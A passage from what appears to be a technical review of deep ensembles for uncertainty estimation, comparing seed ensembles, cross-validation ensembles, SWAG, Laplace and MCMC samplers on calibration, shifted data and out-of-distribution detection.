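Other groups have adopted the method, which shows that they find it practical but isn't evidence that it beats independent seeds. *Precision calibration of calorimeter signals in the ATLAS experiment* (2024) uses a repulsive ensemble to independently check a Bayesian network's uncertainties for energy measurements at a particle detector. The review *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) lists further applications in particle physics and cosmology. In astronomy, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus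 Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies function-space repulsion to networks that separate real detections from false ones, to avoid an ensemble concentrated around a single mode.

### Different data for each member

Another way to make members differ is to train them on different data. This often happens by default in medical image segmentation, where a network outlines organs or other structures. The popular nnU-Net software uses five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and trains five networks, each without one of the parts. Researchers then often reuse the five networks as an ensemble.

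Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, found that seven of ten segmentation studies that claimed to use deep ensembles had used cross-validation instead. They then compared the two methods, with five networks in each ensemble. The seed ensemble's members all trained on the full training set. The table gives the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines (higher is better), and the average calibration error, which is related to ECE.

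| Dataset | Dice, cross-validation | Dice, seeds | Calibration error, cross-validation | Calibration error, seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldAtlas (MRI scans) | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.193 | 0.167 |
| CURVAS (CT scans) | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.196 | 0.183 |
| RIGA (retinal photographs) | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.199 | 0.179 |

Ensembles trained from different seeds were better calibrated than cross-validation ensembles on all three datasets, with almost the same segmentation quality. They were also slightly better at flagging failed segmentations, though those differences weren't statistically significant. Cross-validation's one advantage was that its uncertainty followed disagreements between human annotators slightly more closely on the CT scans and retinal photographs.

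The result agrees with Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' finding that bagging made deep ensembles worse. In both cases, however, the members of the seed ensemble saw more data. Each cross-validation network trained on only 80% of the examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of varying the data from the effect of having less of it. A better test would train every member of the seed ensemble on the same 80% of the data.

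## Does modelling the region around each mode add anything?

Modelling the region around each mode usually improves a single network, and often a small ensemble. In large ensembles, it has helped little on familiar data and has often made the predicted probabilities slightly worse. Much of its effect seems to come from making predictions less confident, which helps an overconfident ensemble and harms an underconfident one.

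### The ensemble as a mixture of points

A Bayesian prediction averages over every possible setting of the weights w, each weighted by its posterior probability given the training data D:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This is Bayesian model averaging. Nobody can compute the integral for a realistic neural network, so practical methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w). Ordinary training replaces it with a single point. A deep ensemble uses one point for each of its M members:

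$$q(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta(w - w_m)$$

Here δ puts all the probability on the trained weights $w_m$. Putting this q into the integral gives the usual ensemble average. To model the region around each mode, we replace each point with a local distribution $q_m$:

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m(w)$$

Prediction then means drawing several sets of weights from each $q_m$ and averaging all their predicted probabilities.

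Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that deep ensembles are a good approximation to Bayesian model averaging, though researchers had often treated them as a non-Bayesian rival to Bayesian methods. Near-copies of one function add almost nothing to this approximation, so a point in a new basin tends to improve it more than another sample from a basin the ensemble already covers.

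One study tested this on a small curve-fitting problem, using 200 runs of an accurate but slow sampler as the reference. An ensemble of 50 networks was closer to the reference than a variational method that covered one basin and was far too confident between clusters of data. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer still, while drawing more samples from the variational method barely helped.

This supports using several modes, but it doesn't settle whether we also need to model the region around each one, which is a smaller correction by Wilson and Izmailov's argument.

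### Two ways to describe a region

SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian, estimates the shape of a region from the path that training takes through it:

1. Start from a trained network and keep training at a constant learning rate, so that the weights go on moving around the region.
2. Save the weights after each epoch, giving $w_1, \dots, w_T$.
3. Use their average, $w_{\text{SWA}}$, as the centre of a normal distribution.
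4. Use their spread as its covariance.

The covariance has two parts. The first is the variance of each weight taken separately. The second uses only the last R saved networks and records which weights moved together:

$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{t=T-R+1}^{T}(w_t-\bar w_R)(w_t-\bar w_R)^\top$$

where $\bar w_R$ is the average of those R networks. The local distribution is then

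$$q_m(w) = \mathcal{N}\Bigl(w_{\text{SWA}},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Using the centre alone gives a single network, called SWA. This is a useful control because SWAG both moves the member to a new point and adds a distribution around it.

The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the loss instead. It centres a normal distribution on the trained weights, with covariance equal to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (including the penalty that represents the prior). The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so the usual version covers only the last layer and leaves the earlier weights fixed.

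Both methods tend to make confident predictions less confident. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier has a logit of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. If the logit varies around 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the average probability is about 0.87.

### The case for MultiSWAG

Wilson and Izmailov ran SWAG from several random seeds and called the result MultiSWAG. They drew 20 networks from each SWAG distribution, so an ensemble with five seeds averages 100 networks. In their version, training takes no longer than for an ordinary deep ensemble, but prediction takes 20 times as many forward passes.

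The MultiSWAG experiments used CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The main example is a PreResNet-20, a variant of the 20-layer ResNet, on images with Gaussian blur. With only a few seeds, MultiSWAG had a lower NLL than a deep ensemble at every level of blur. On heavily blurred images, its NLL stayed clearly lower even with many seeds. Most other corruptions showed similar trends.

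Averaging the predictions of only the SWA centres, one per seed, also beat the deep ensemble for small numbers of seeds. This control needs no extra forward passes and leaves out the spread around each centre, so part of MultiSWAG's lead came from better ensemble members.

Fort and colleagues also compared independent seeds, sampling around one solution, and a combination of the two. They took the results as further support for their explanation of why seeds work.

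Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, found much less benefit on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They built ensembles of up to 16 members with three architectures and explored each mode in three ways:

- saving a network after each of the last ten epochs, at a small constant learning rate
- fitting a variational distribution to the last layer
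- sampling the last layer with MCMC, using a small weighted subset of the training data to save computation.

The two last-layer methods mostly gave the same Brier scores as ordinary networks. The extra epochs improved some ensembles, but averaging all ten saved networks gave almost the same result as using only the final one. The improvement therefore came from better individual members, and the variety around them added almost nothing. Holodnak and Wollaber think their simple methods produced too little variety within each mode, and they don't conclude that exploring modes is useless.

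### A larger test

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, made the most thorough comparison. They trained 30 networks from different seeds in each of five settings:

- Wide ResNets with 16 and 28 layers on CIFAR-10
- the 16-layer version on CIFAR-100
- a small language model, trained from scratch, on the sentiment dataset SST-2
- a graph network that predicts the energy of molecules in the QM9 dataset.

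They added local structure to every network after training, which separates the effect of local structure from the effect of finding the modes. For each ensemble size (2, 5, 10 and 20), they drew 30 random combinations of networks and used 200 weight samples in total for each prediction.

Besides SWAG and last-layer Laplace, they tested Laplace refined by a normalizing flow, a learned transformation that can bend a normal distribution into other shapes. They ranked the five methods from 1 (best) to 5 for every dataset and seed. Each cell below gives the average rank on likelihood, then the average rank on ECE.

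| Method | 1 member | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 4.6 / 4.1 | 4.1 / 2.8 | 2.7 / 1.9 | 2.2 / 2.0 | 2.2 / 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 3.8 | 2.6 / 2.7 | 2.6 / 2.3 | 2.6 / 2.3 |
| SWAG | 1.4 / 2.2 | 1.7 / 2.9 | 2.4 / 3.4 | 2.9 / 3.4 | 3.1 / 3.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 / 2.8 | 3.1 / 2.6 | 3.5 / 3.3 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.4 / 3.7 |
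| Laplace with a flow | 2.4 / 1.8 | 3.2 / 2.9 | 3.8 / 3.7 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 3.6 / 3.6 |

The ranking of methods by likelihood almost reverses as the ensemble grows. A single ordinary network ranks last, but ensembles of 10 or 20 ordinary networks rank first. SWA ranks second at both sizes, so the top two methods are the two that don't model a distribution around each mode.

Ranks don't show how large the differences are, so the next table gives the NLL for single networks and for ensembles of 20. Lower is better. The QM9 values are negative because the probability density of a continuous quantity can exceed 1.

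| Setting | Members | Ordinary | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 layers | 1 | 0.222 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.208 |
| | 20 | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 1 | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.146 | 0.187 |
| | 20 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| CIFAR-100, 16 layers | 1 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.997 |
| | 20 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 | 0.779 |
| SST-2 | 1 | 0.412 | 0.486 | 0.401 | 0.412 |
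| | 20 | 0.388 | 0.420 | 0.397 | 0.388 |
| QM9 | 1 | −3.091 | −3.160 | −3.152 | −3.126 |
| | 20 | −3.356 | −3.424 | −3.382 | −3.355 |

With 20 members, an ensemble of points, either ordinary networks or SWA, has the lowest NLL in every row, with one tie on SST-2. Adding local structure raises the NLL only slightly, and by much less than adding seeds lowers it. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-100, adding seeds lowered the NLL from 1.022 to 0.755.

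The QM9 results show why MultiSWAG needs to be compared with an SWA ensemble as well as an ordinary deep ensemble. MultiSWAG beat the ordinary ensemble, but the SWA ensemble did better still. Averaging each member's weights helped, and spreading probability around those averages undid part of the improvement.

Ensembles with local structure generally had a higher AUROC for OOD detection than ordinary ones. When the ensembles were small, those with local structure also had better likelihood on familiar data. With 10 or 20 members, their AUROC advantage was very small and their likelihood on familiar data was worse. The best method varied between datasets, and on QM9 it was again the SWA ensemble.

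### Why large ensembles lose the benefit

Jordahn and colleagues first ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. Performance had levelled off by 200 weight samples, so drawing more wouldn't have closed it. Weighting the members equally wasn't the problem either, since the best weights learned from validation data on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were almost perfectly equal.

They then multiplied all the local covariances by a factor between 0.001 and 1, which shrinks each distribution towards a point. A factor below 1 nearly always improved the likelihood. For MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate value beat both the full distribution and the ordinary ensemble, most clearly with 5 and 10 members. Local structure can therefore help a medium-sized ensemble, but the width that suits a single network is too large for an ensemble member.

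One explanation they suggest for this is that averaging calibrated networks can make the ensemble underconfident, as happened with the LoRA ensemble on CIFAR-100. They chose the settings of each local distribution to give the best likelihood for a single network, which also tends to calibrate that network.

The reason is a simple inequality. The highest probability in an average can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities:

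$$\max_y \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(y \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_y p_m(y \mid x)$$

Averaging never raises mean confidence, but it usually raises accuracy. If confidence matched accuracy before averaging, it will usually be too low afterward.

On CIFAR-100, a single SWAG network was 74.4% accurate with an ECE of 0.020, so its mean confidence was at most 76.4%. The ensemble of 20 can't be more confident than that on average, but it was 79.4% accurate, so it must have been underconfident by at least 3 percentage points. Its ECE was 0.079.

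An ordinary network's confidence has more room to fall. The network was 73.6% accurate with an ECE of 0.066, so its mean confidence could have been as high as 80.2%. The ensemble of 20 was 79.2% accurate, with an ECE of 0.049.

The ranks are based on scores that are not temperature-scaled, and a temperature below 1 would correct at least some of MultiSWAG's underconfidence. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was slightly higher than the ordinary ensemble's, so its deficit in likelihood might shrink or disappear with scaling. The comparison shows that adding individually tuned local distributions to a large ensemble is a poor default, but not that the regions around the modes contain no useful information.

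The same mechanism could explain much of MultiSWAG's success on blurred images. Networks tend to be overconfident on corrupted inputs, so extra softening would help there even in a large ensemble. Softening can't fully explain the AUROC results, because AUROC depends only on ranking.

### The same training budget

Comparing ensembles with equal numbers of members also favours SWAG by allowing it more training. Jordahn and colleagues trained each 16-layer Wide ResNet for up to 100 epochs, then ran another 100 to collect the SWAG statistics, so one SWAG member took about as much training as two ordinary networks.

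| Training, in ordinary runs | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: SWAG | CIFAR-100: ordinary | CIFAR-100: SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.885 | 0.960 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.149 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.145 | 0.755 | 0.782 |

With the same amount of training, ensembles from ordinary random seeds have the lower NLL in every row, even when the ensembles are smallest. These figures exclude tuning, for which Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 learning rates for each network.

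The 28-layer network is an exception. SWAG added only 25 epochs to a run of up to 200, and one SWAG network had an NLL of 0.146, compared with 0.161 for two ordinary networks. But SWAG needs more computation and memory for prediction, since it stores a low-rank covariance and runs many sampled networks. Last-layer Laplace needs much less because the earlier layers run only once per member. Jordahn and colleagues recommend considering last-layer Laplace when memory limits the number of members, and otherwise adding more seeds.

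### Are crude approximations to blame?

SWAG and Laplace assume a normal distribution, and last-layer methods leave out uncertainty in most of the network. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that these crude approximations may be the problem. The evidence from their flow experiment is mixed, since a more flexible flow improved the likelihood of 20-member ensembles on QM9 but worsened it on CIFAR-100.

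A stronger test replaces these approximations with an accurate sampler. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a moving object, gives it a random push, and follows its motion across the loss landscape. Repeating this many times produces samples from the posterior. In its accurate form, HMC uses the whole training set at every step, which takes an enormous amount of computation. According to Jordahn and colleagues, some chains (sequences of samples) in the largest such experiment needed more than 60 million epochs on CIFAR-10.

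*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that experiment and finds that Bayesian networks can clearly outperform both standard training and deep ensembles. This contradicts an earlier paper, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, in which the posterior gave systematically worse predictions than simpler methods.

Even HMC may not sample the full posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) examined the ResNet-20 samples from the large experiment and found that accuracy differed between chains by up to 8% on some corruptions, far more than it did between samples from the same chain. The chains had apparently explored different regions, so the starting point still mattered.

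### Accurate averaging can fail on corrupted images

The advantage of HMC disappears on many corrupted images. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for a ResNet-20, HMC beat a single ordinary network by more than 5 points on the normal CIFAR-10 test set. On heavily pixelated images, HMC was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

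They found the same pattern with a smaller convolutional network. HMC beat an ensemble of ten networks on normal CIFAR-10 images but did worse than even one ordinary network on most corruptions. On MNIST digits with added fog or brightness, one version of HMC was no more accurate than random guessing, while the deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

The clearest cause is pixels that never vary in training. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black (zero), so the weights attached to them have no effect on the training loss, and their posterior is the same as their prior. HMC correctly draws these weights at random from the prior, whereas ordinary training pushes them to zero because it penalises large weights.

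Suppose 100 such pixels take the value 0.5 in a corrupted image, and the prior for each weight has a standard deviation of 1. The input to each hidden unit then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{100} = 5$ in an HMC sample, but doesn't change in the ordinary network. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same problem arises with any linear dependency among the inputs, and that a prior with little variance in those directions makes the networks more robust.

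SWAG should largely avoid this failure, because a weight that the penalty keeps near zero hardly moves during training, so SWAG assigns it almost no variance. MultiSWAG's good results on blurred images are therefore unlikely to come from matching the true posterior closely, since with a standard prior a closer match can make predictions on corrupted images worse.

### Starting accurate samplers from trained networks

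HMC isn't a clean test of local structure, because a chain can in principle visit several modes. A more direct test starts one accurate sampler from each member of a deep ensemble. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, do this with a method they call MILE. Their sampler moves the weights θ at constant speed in a direction u:

$$d\theta = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla\log p(\theta \mid D)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dW\right)$$

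Here d is the number of weights. The gradient steers the motion towards probable weights, the random term η dW keeps it from settling into a repetitive path, and the factor $(I - uu^\top)$ keeps the speed constant, so only the direction changes. MILE runs each chain for 50,000 adjustment steps and 10,000 sampling steps, then keeps 100 or 1,000 of the samples.

The table shows the NLL on some of the classification tasks. IMDB is a set of film reviews.

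| Task | Weights in the network | One chain | Deep ensemble | MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 2,386 | 0.315 | 0.318 | 0.313 |
| MNIST | 7,452 | 0.209 | 0.179 | 0.129 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 7,452 | 0.684 | 0.486 | 0.430 |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger network | 61,706 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| IMDB, trained from scratch | 68,448 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| IMDB, pretrained word vectors | 55,778 | 0.583 | 0.562 | 0.481 |

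MILE matched or beat the deep ensemble on every task here, and beat it on all six regression datasets. This is the best evidence that sampling accurately around each mode can improve on using several modes alone.

However, MILE used more computing time than the ensemble it was compared with. On most of the regression datasets, sampling took about as long as training the ensemble or somewhat longer, so a fairer baseline would have at least twice as many members. Part of the gain probably also comes from better individual members. On a dataset of building energy use, MILE cut the root mean squared error from 0.120 to 0.034, which suggests that the starting networks had not fitted the data well.

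MILE also needs the whole training set for every step. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement by using the randomness of small batches in place of the noise term. Batch noise is stronger for some weights than for others, which biases the samples, so their method (pSMILE) rescales the gradients to make the noise more even. It also rejects steps with unusually large numerical errors. Without this safeguard, the sampler failed on large networks.

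| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: accuracy | NLL | Imagenette, vision transformer: accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.0% | 0.303 | 76.9% | 0.986 |
| Cyclical MCMC | 91.4% | 0.258 | 76.4% | 0.782 |
| pSMILE | 91.4% | 0.260 | 77.3% | 0.771 |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the transformer has 22 million weights. Both samplers had a much lower NLL than the deep ensemble, but the CIFAR-10 baseline is weak. Zamyatin and colleagues' deep ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks reached 95.2% accuracy, so longer or better training might have helped more than sampling did. On Imagenette, accuracy barely changed while NLL fell by about a fifth. This often means that confidence matches accuracy more closely overall, and temperature scaling might have given much of the same improvement.

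## Do several modes help on shifted and out-of-distribution data?

An ensemble of several modes usually does better on shifted and out-of-distribution data than a single network of the same architecture. A larger single network can often match it on shifted data. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary ensembles of independent seeds, so it supports using several modes but provides little information about deliberately training for distinct ones.

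A shifted image still belongs to one of the training classes but looks different from the training images, for example because it is blurred or comes from another collection. If an image's class was absent from training, none of the classifier's labels is correct for it, so the classifier can at best flag it. Many papers call both kinds of image out-of-distribution, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are.

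### Calibration as corruption grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made an influential early comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet, then tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the images (16 types of corruption at five levels). The deep ensembles had ten members. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over the corrupted versions.

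| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage is clearest on the most damaging corruptions. Temperature scaling fitted to clean images was enough for mild corruption on CIFAR-10, where its lower-quartile ECE was 0.022 compared with 0.031 for the ensemble, but it was not enough for heavier corruption.

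The ensemble wasn't best on every test. Variational inference did better than the ensemble on MNIST digits that were rotated or shifted sideways. The researchers also tested a model that predicts ad clicks, replacing some input categories with random ones. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, but its median ECE of 0.100 was no better than a single network's 0.097, and MC dropout had 0.085.

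Ovadia and colleagues checked whether the ensemble did well only because it had more weights. They doubled the number of filters in the single network and the dropout network, and neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. This is a weak control because doubling the filters gives about four times as many weights, while the ensemble had ten times as many as the original single network.

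### Equal accuracy, unequal detection

Networks with almost the same accuracy on familiar images can differ greatly in how well they help detect unfamiliar ones. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) trained five DenseNet121 networks on ImageNet from different seeds. Their accuracies ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%, but when the RankFeat detector was used to flag photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals, its false positive rate (FPR95) was 46.58% with one network and 84.70% with another.

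The choice of seed could even reverse the ranking of two detectors, RankFeat and Energy, so a researcher who tested only one seed could recommend the wrong one. With one seed, RankFeat had an FPR95 of 84.70% and Energy had 53.31%. With another, RankFeat had 46.58% and Energy had 60.92%.

The extreme range is partly due to RankFeat itself. With maximum softmax probability, the simplest detector, the five networks' FPR95 on the same photographs ranged only from 55.7% to 61.0%.

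### Averaging before scoring

Most of the detectors that Fang and colleagues used look at more than the final probabilities:

- **Maximum softmax probability** flags inputs whose most probable class has a low probability.
- **ODIN** does the same after dividing the logits by a very high temperature.
- **Energy** adds up the exponentials of the logits and takes the logarithm. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
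- **GradNorm** measures the gradient that would result from comparing the prediction with equal probabilities for all classes.
- **Mahalanobis** measures how far the network's internal features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how the features vary together.
- **RankFeat** removes the strongest component of the internal features, then computes Energy from the changed logits.

For the first three, Fang and colleagues average the networks' logits and compute one score from the result. If $z_{i,c}$ is network i's logit for class c, the Energy score of N networks is

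$$S(x) = \log\sum_c \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,c}(x)\Bigr)$$

When applied to an ensemble, RankFeat removes the strongest component within each network before averaging the logits. GradNorm starts from the averaged logits, then averages the size of the gradient over the networks. Mahalanobis averages the networks' internal features.

Disagreement between networks affects these scores, although none of them measures it directly. Suppose two networks both give the logits 6 and 0 for two classes. Each has an Energy of 6.00, and so does their average. If the second network gives 0 and 6 instead, each still has an Energy of 6.00, but the averaged logits are 3 and 3, which have an Energy of 3.69. Two confident networks that contradict each other therefore make an input look unfamiliar.

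Averaging features is harder to justify, because networks from different seeds have no common order for their hidden units. Fang and colleagues raise a similar concern about mixing architectures.

The next table gives the average FPR95 over four collections of unfamiliar images, calculated from their results. The "best single" column shows the network that did best with each detector, which nobody could have identified in advance without OOD data. The vision transformer is a T2T-ViT-14 trained from scratch on ImageNet.

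| Detector | DenseNet121: average single | DenseNet121: best single | DenseNet121: four networks | Transformer: average single | Transformer: two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.0% | 65.4% | 63.9% | 60.4% | 58.0% |
| ODIN | 57.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 58.1% | 54.9% |
| Energy | 56.2% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 67.3% | 60.3% |
| GradNorm | 71.7% | 69.3% | 67.2% | – | – |
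| Mahalanobis | 78.4% | 75.3% | 71.8% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| RankFeat | 55.4% | 43.1% | 37.7% | 69.6% | 63.2% |

An ensemble of four DenseNets beat the best single DenseNet with every detector. The gain was largest for RankFeat, whose performance also varied most between seeds. Most of the error rates were still high. With Energy, for example, the ensemble accepted about half of the unfamiliar images.

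Ensembling also made the results more consistent. The standard deviation of RankFeat's FPR95 on the plant and animal photographs fell from 14.0 points for single networks to 5.4 for groups of four. The real improvement is probably smaller, because any two groups of four drawn from the same five networks share at least three members.

The "mode ensemble" of Fang and colleagues is an ordinary deep ensemble with a different averaging step. Its independently seeded networks detected unfamiliar images better than an ensemble of networks sampled around one trained solution. Both results support the claim that several modes beat one, but neither tests whether deliberate multi-mode training beats independent seeds. The best OOD evidence on that question is still the mixed results of repulsion and the very small AUROC gains from local structure in large ensembles.

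### An ensemble or one larger network?

A single network with as many weights as the whole ensemble is a tougher baseline. Fang and colleagues compared three DenseNet121s with one ResNet50 on ImageNet, and three ResNet18s with one Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with roughly the same total number of parameters on each side. The figures are again FPR95, averaged over four collections for ImageNet and five for CIFAR-10.

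| Detector | ImageNet: three DenseNet121s | ImageNet: one ResNet50 | CIFAR-10: three ResNet18s | CIFAR-10: one Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 64.1% | 67.1% | 57.3% | 47.7% |
| ODIN | 53.2% | 58.4% | 40.7% | 29.5% |
| Energy | 51.3% | 57.9% | 41.2% | 30.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 72.6% | 83.2% | 46.9% | 40.5% |

With all four detectors, the ensemble won on ImageNet and the single network won on CIFAR-10. Training time may help to explain this, because the winner took longer to train in both cases. In Fang and colleagues' timings, three DenseNets took 3.75 times as long to train on ImageNet as one ResNet50 on the same type and number of GPUs. On CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet took 1.8 times as long as three ResNet18s. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of several modes against one, even though the parameter counts are equal.

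### Does disagreement carry extra information?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) present the strongest challenge to the usual account of deep ensembles. They accept that an ensemble outperforms its own members, but argue that a better single network can provide the same benefits.

They began with the idea that ensembles recognise shifted data because their members disagree more on it. Like entropy, the quadratic measure $U(p) = 1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$ splits an ensemble's uncertainty into the members' average uncertainty and their disagreement:

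$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m) + \sum_y \text{Var}_m\bigl[p_m(y)\bigr]$$

For the earlier pair of members at 0.9 and 0.3, the total uncertainty is 0.48, of which 0.30 is the members' average uncertainty and 0.18 is disagreement between them.

Abe and colleagues built five-member ensembles with ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But when the researchers compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain, the difference typically shrank to a few per cent. A few combinations of network and artificial corruption were exceptions, but they followed no consistent pattern.

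So after accounting for the members' average uncertainty, disagreement adds very little evidence that an image is shifted. An exact Bayesian model would behave differently. In a small curve-fitting example with a Gaussian process, whose posterior can be computed exactly, uncertainty about the model was higher away from the training data even after the same adjustment for average uncertainty.

Fort and colleagues found high divergences on SVHN, but they didn't adjust for each network's own uncertainty, so their finding doesn't contradict this result. But Abe and colleagues tested only images from the training classes, so their result may not extend to new classes. Their result may also depend on how many ambiguous images the ordinary data contains. Disagreement alone worked fairly well for Steger and colleagues' ordinary ensemble, perhaps because members trained on ambiguous digits can agree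 that a digit is ambiguous.

The argument also has a practical limit, because Abe and colleagues adjusted for the average uncertainty of five networks, which someone with only one network can't compute.

### Matching the ensemble's accuracy

Abe and colleagues next looked for a single network that performs as well as an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ResNet18s was 94.26% accurate and one wider ResNet was 94.28%. On CIFAR-10.1, the newer test set, the ensemble was 86.10% accurate and the wider network 86.26%. Their Brier scores were also almost identical on both datasets.

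The ensemble and the wider network also improved on the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues measured how much each reduced the Brier score relative to a single ResNet18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet18 and are large where it did badly. But the same effect applies when comparing two ensembles or two single networks, and the improvements in those pairs were about as similar as those of the ensemble and the wider network.

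A broader test used the concept of effective robustness. Researchers had found that a network's accuracy on ordinary data largely predicts its accuracy on shifted data. A model is effectively robust if it does better on shifted data than this relationship predicts. In symbols, if β is the curve fitted to single networks,

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{score on shifted data} - \beta(\text{score on ordinary data})$$

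Abe and colleagues used 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and ensembles they trained themselves. Ensembles followed the same trends as single networks in accuracy, NLL and Brier score. When an ensemble had a lower NLL on shifted data, the improvement was about what its lower NLL on unshifted data would predict.

Ensembles that mixed architectures also followed these trends, which suggests that mixing architectures adds no robustness beyond its effect on ordinary performance. Few other results on shifted data address deliberate diversity.

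ECE was the exception, because a network's ECE on ordinary data barely predicted its ECE on shifted data. On CIFAR-10.1, the ensembles did somewhat better than single networks with a similar ECE on ordinary data. These results are compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' finding, based largely on ECE, that ensembles stay better calibrated under heavy corruption. Ovadia and colleagues also never matched their wider network to the ensemble's accuracy, so the fact that it still did worse than the ensemble doesn't refute Abe and colleagues.

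### How far do the two accounts conflict?

Fang and colleagues find that ensembles substantially improve OOD detection, while Abe and colleagues find nothing special about them on OOD data. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between new classes and shifted images, and from the choice of baseline. Fang and colleagues mainly compare an ensemble with its own members, which Abe and colleagues agree it should outperform. When Fang and colleagues compared ensembles with larger single networks instead, the ensembles did better in some cases and worse in others.

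Accuracy on familiar images clearly doesn't predict how well RankFeat will detect new classes, since five networks with almost the same accuracy had false positive rates between 47% and 85%. It's therefore unsafe to extend Abe and colleagues' conclusion from shifted images to new classes without a further test. That test would compare an ensemble with a larger network that has equal accuracy on familiar images and uses the same detector.

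### How averaging hides disagreement

Larger networks raise a different problem, because disagreement between them may shrink even where they should be uncertain. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, by Andreas Kirsch, explains how this could happen by dividing a large ensemble into groups and treating each group's average prediction as a single member. The total disagreement then splits exactly:

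$$\text{total} = \text{disagreement between groups} + \text{disagreement within groups}$$

As the groups grow, their averages converge on the same prediction, so disagreement between groups falls to zero even though the individual networks disagree as much as before. With the quadratic measure, the expected variance between averages of M independent networks is 1/M of the variance between single networks. The averages of two groups of 12 would therefore vary only a twelfth as much as two individual networks.

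Kirsch divided 24 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12, and averaged the predictions within each group. As the groups grew, their disagreement on SVHN fell sharply, and the AUROC for detecting SVHN from that disagreement slowly declined. Some of the decline in AUROC may arise simply because two averages give a noisier estimate of disagreement than 24 networks do.

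Kirsch proposes that similar averaging inside wide networks explains why disagreement fell with width on MNIST. Disagreement also fell on unfamiliar images, but the AUROC for detecting Fashion-MNIST images rose slightly because the ranking of the images improved even as the scores shrank. A threshold chosen for small networks could still miss most unfamiliar images when applied to wide ones.

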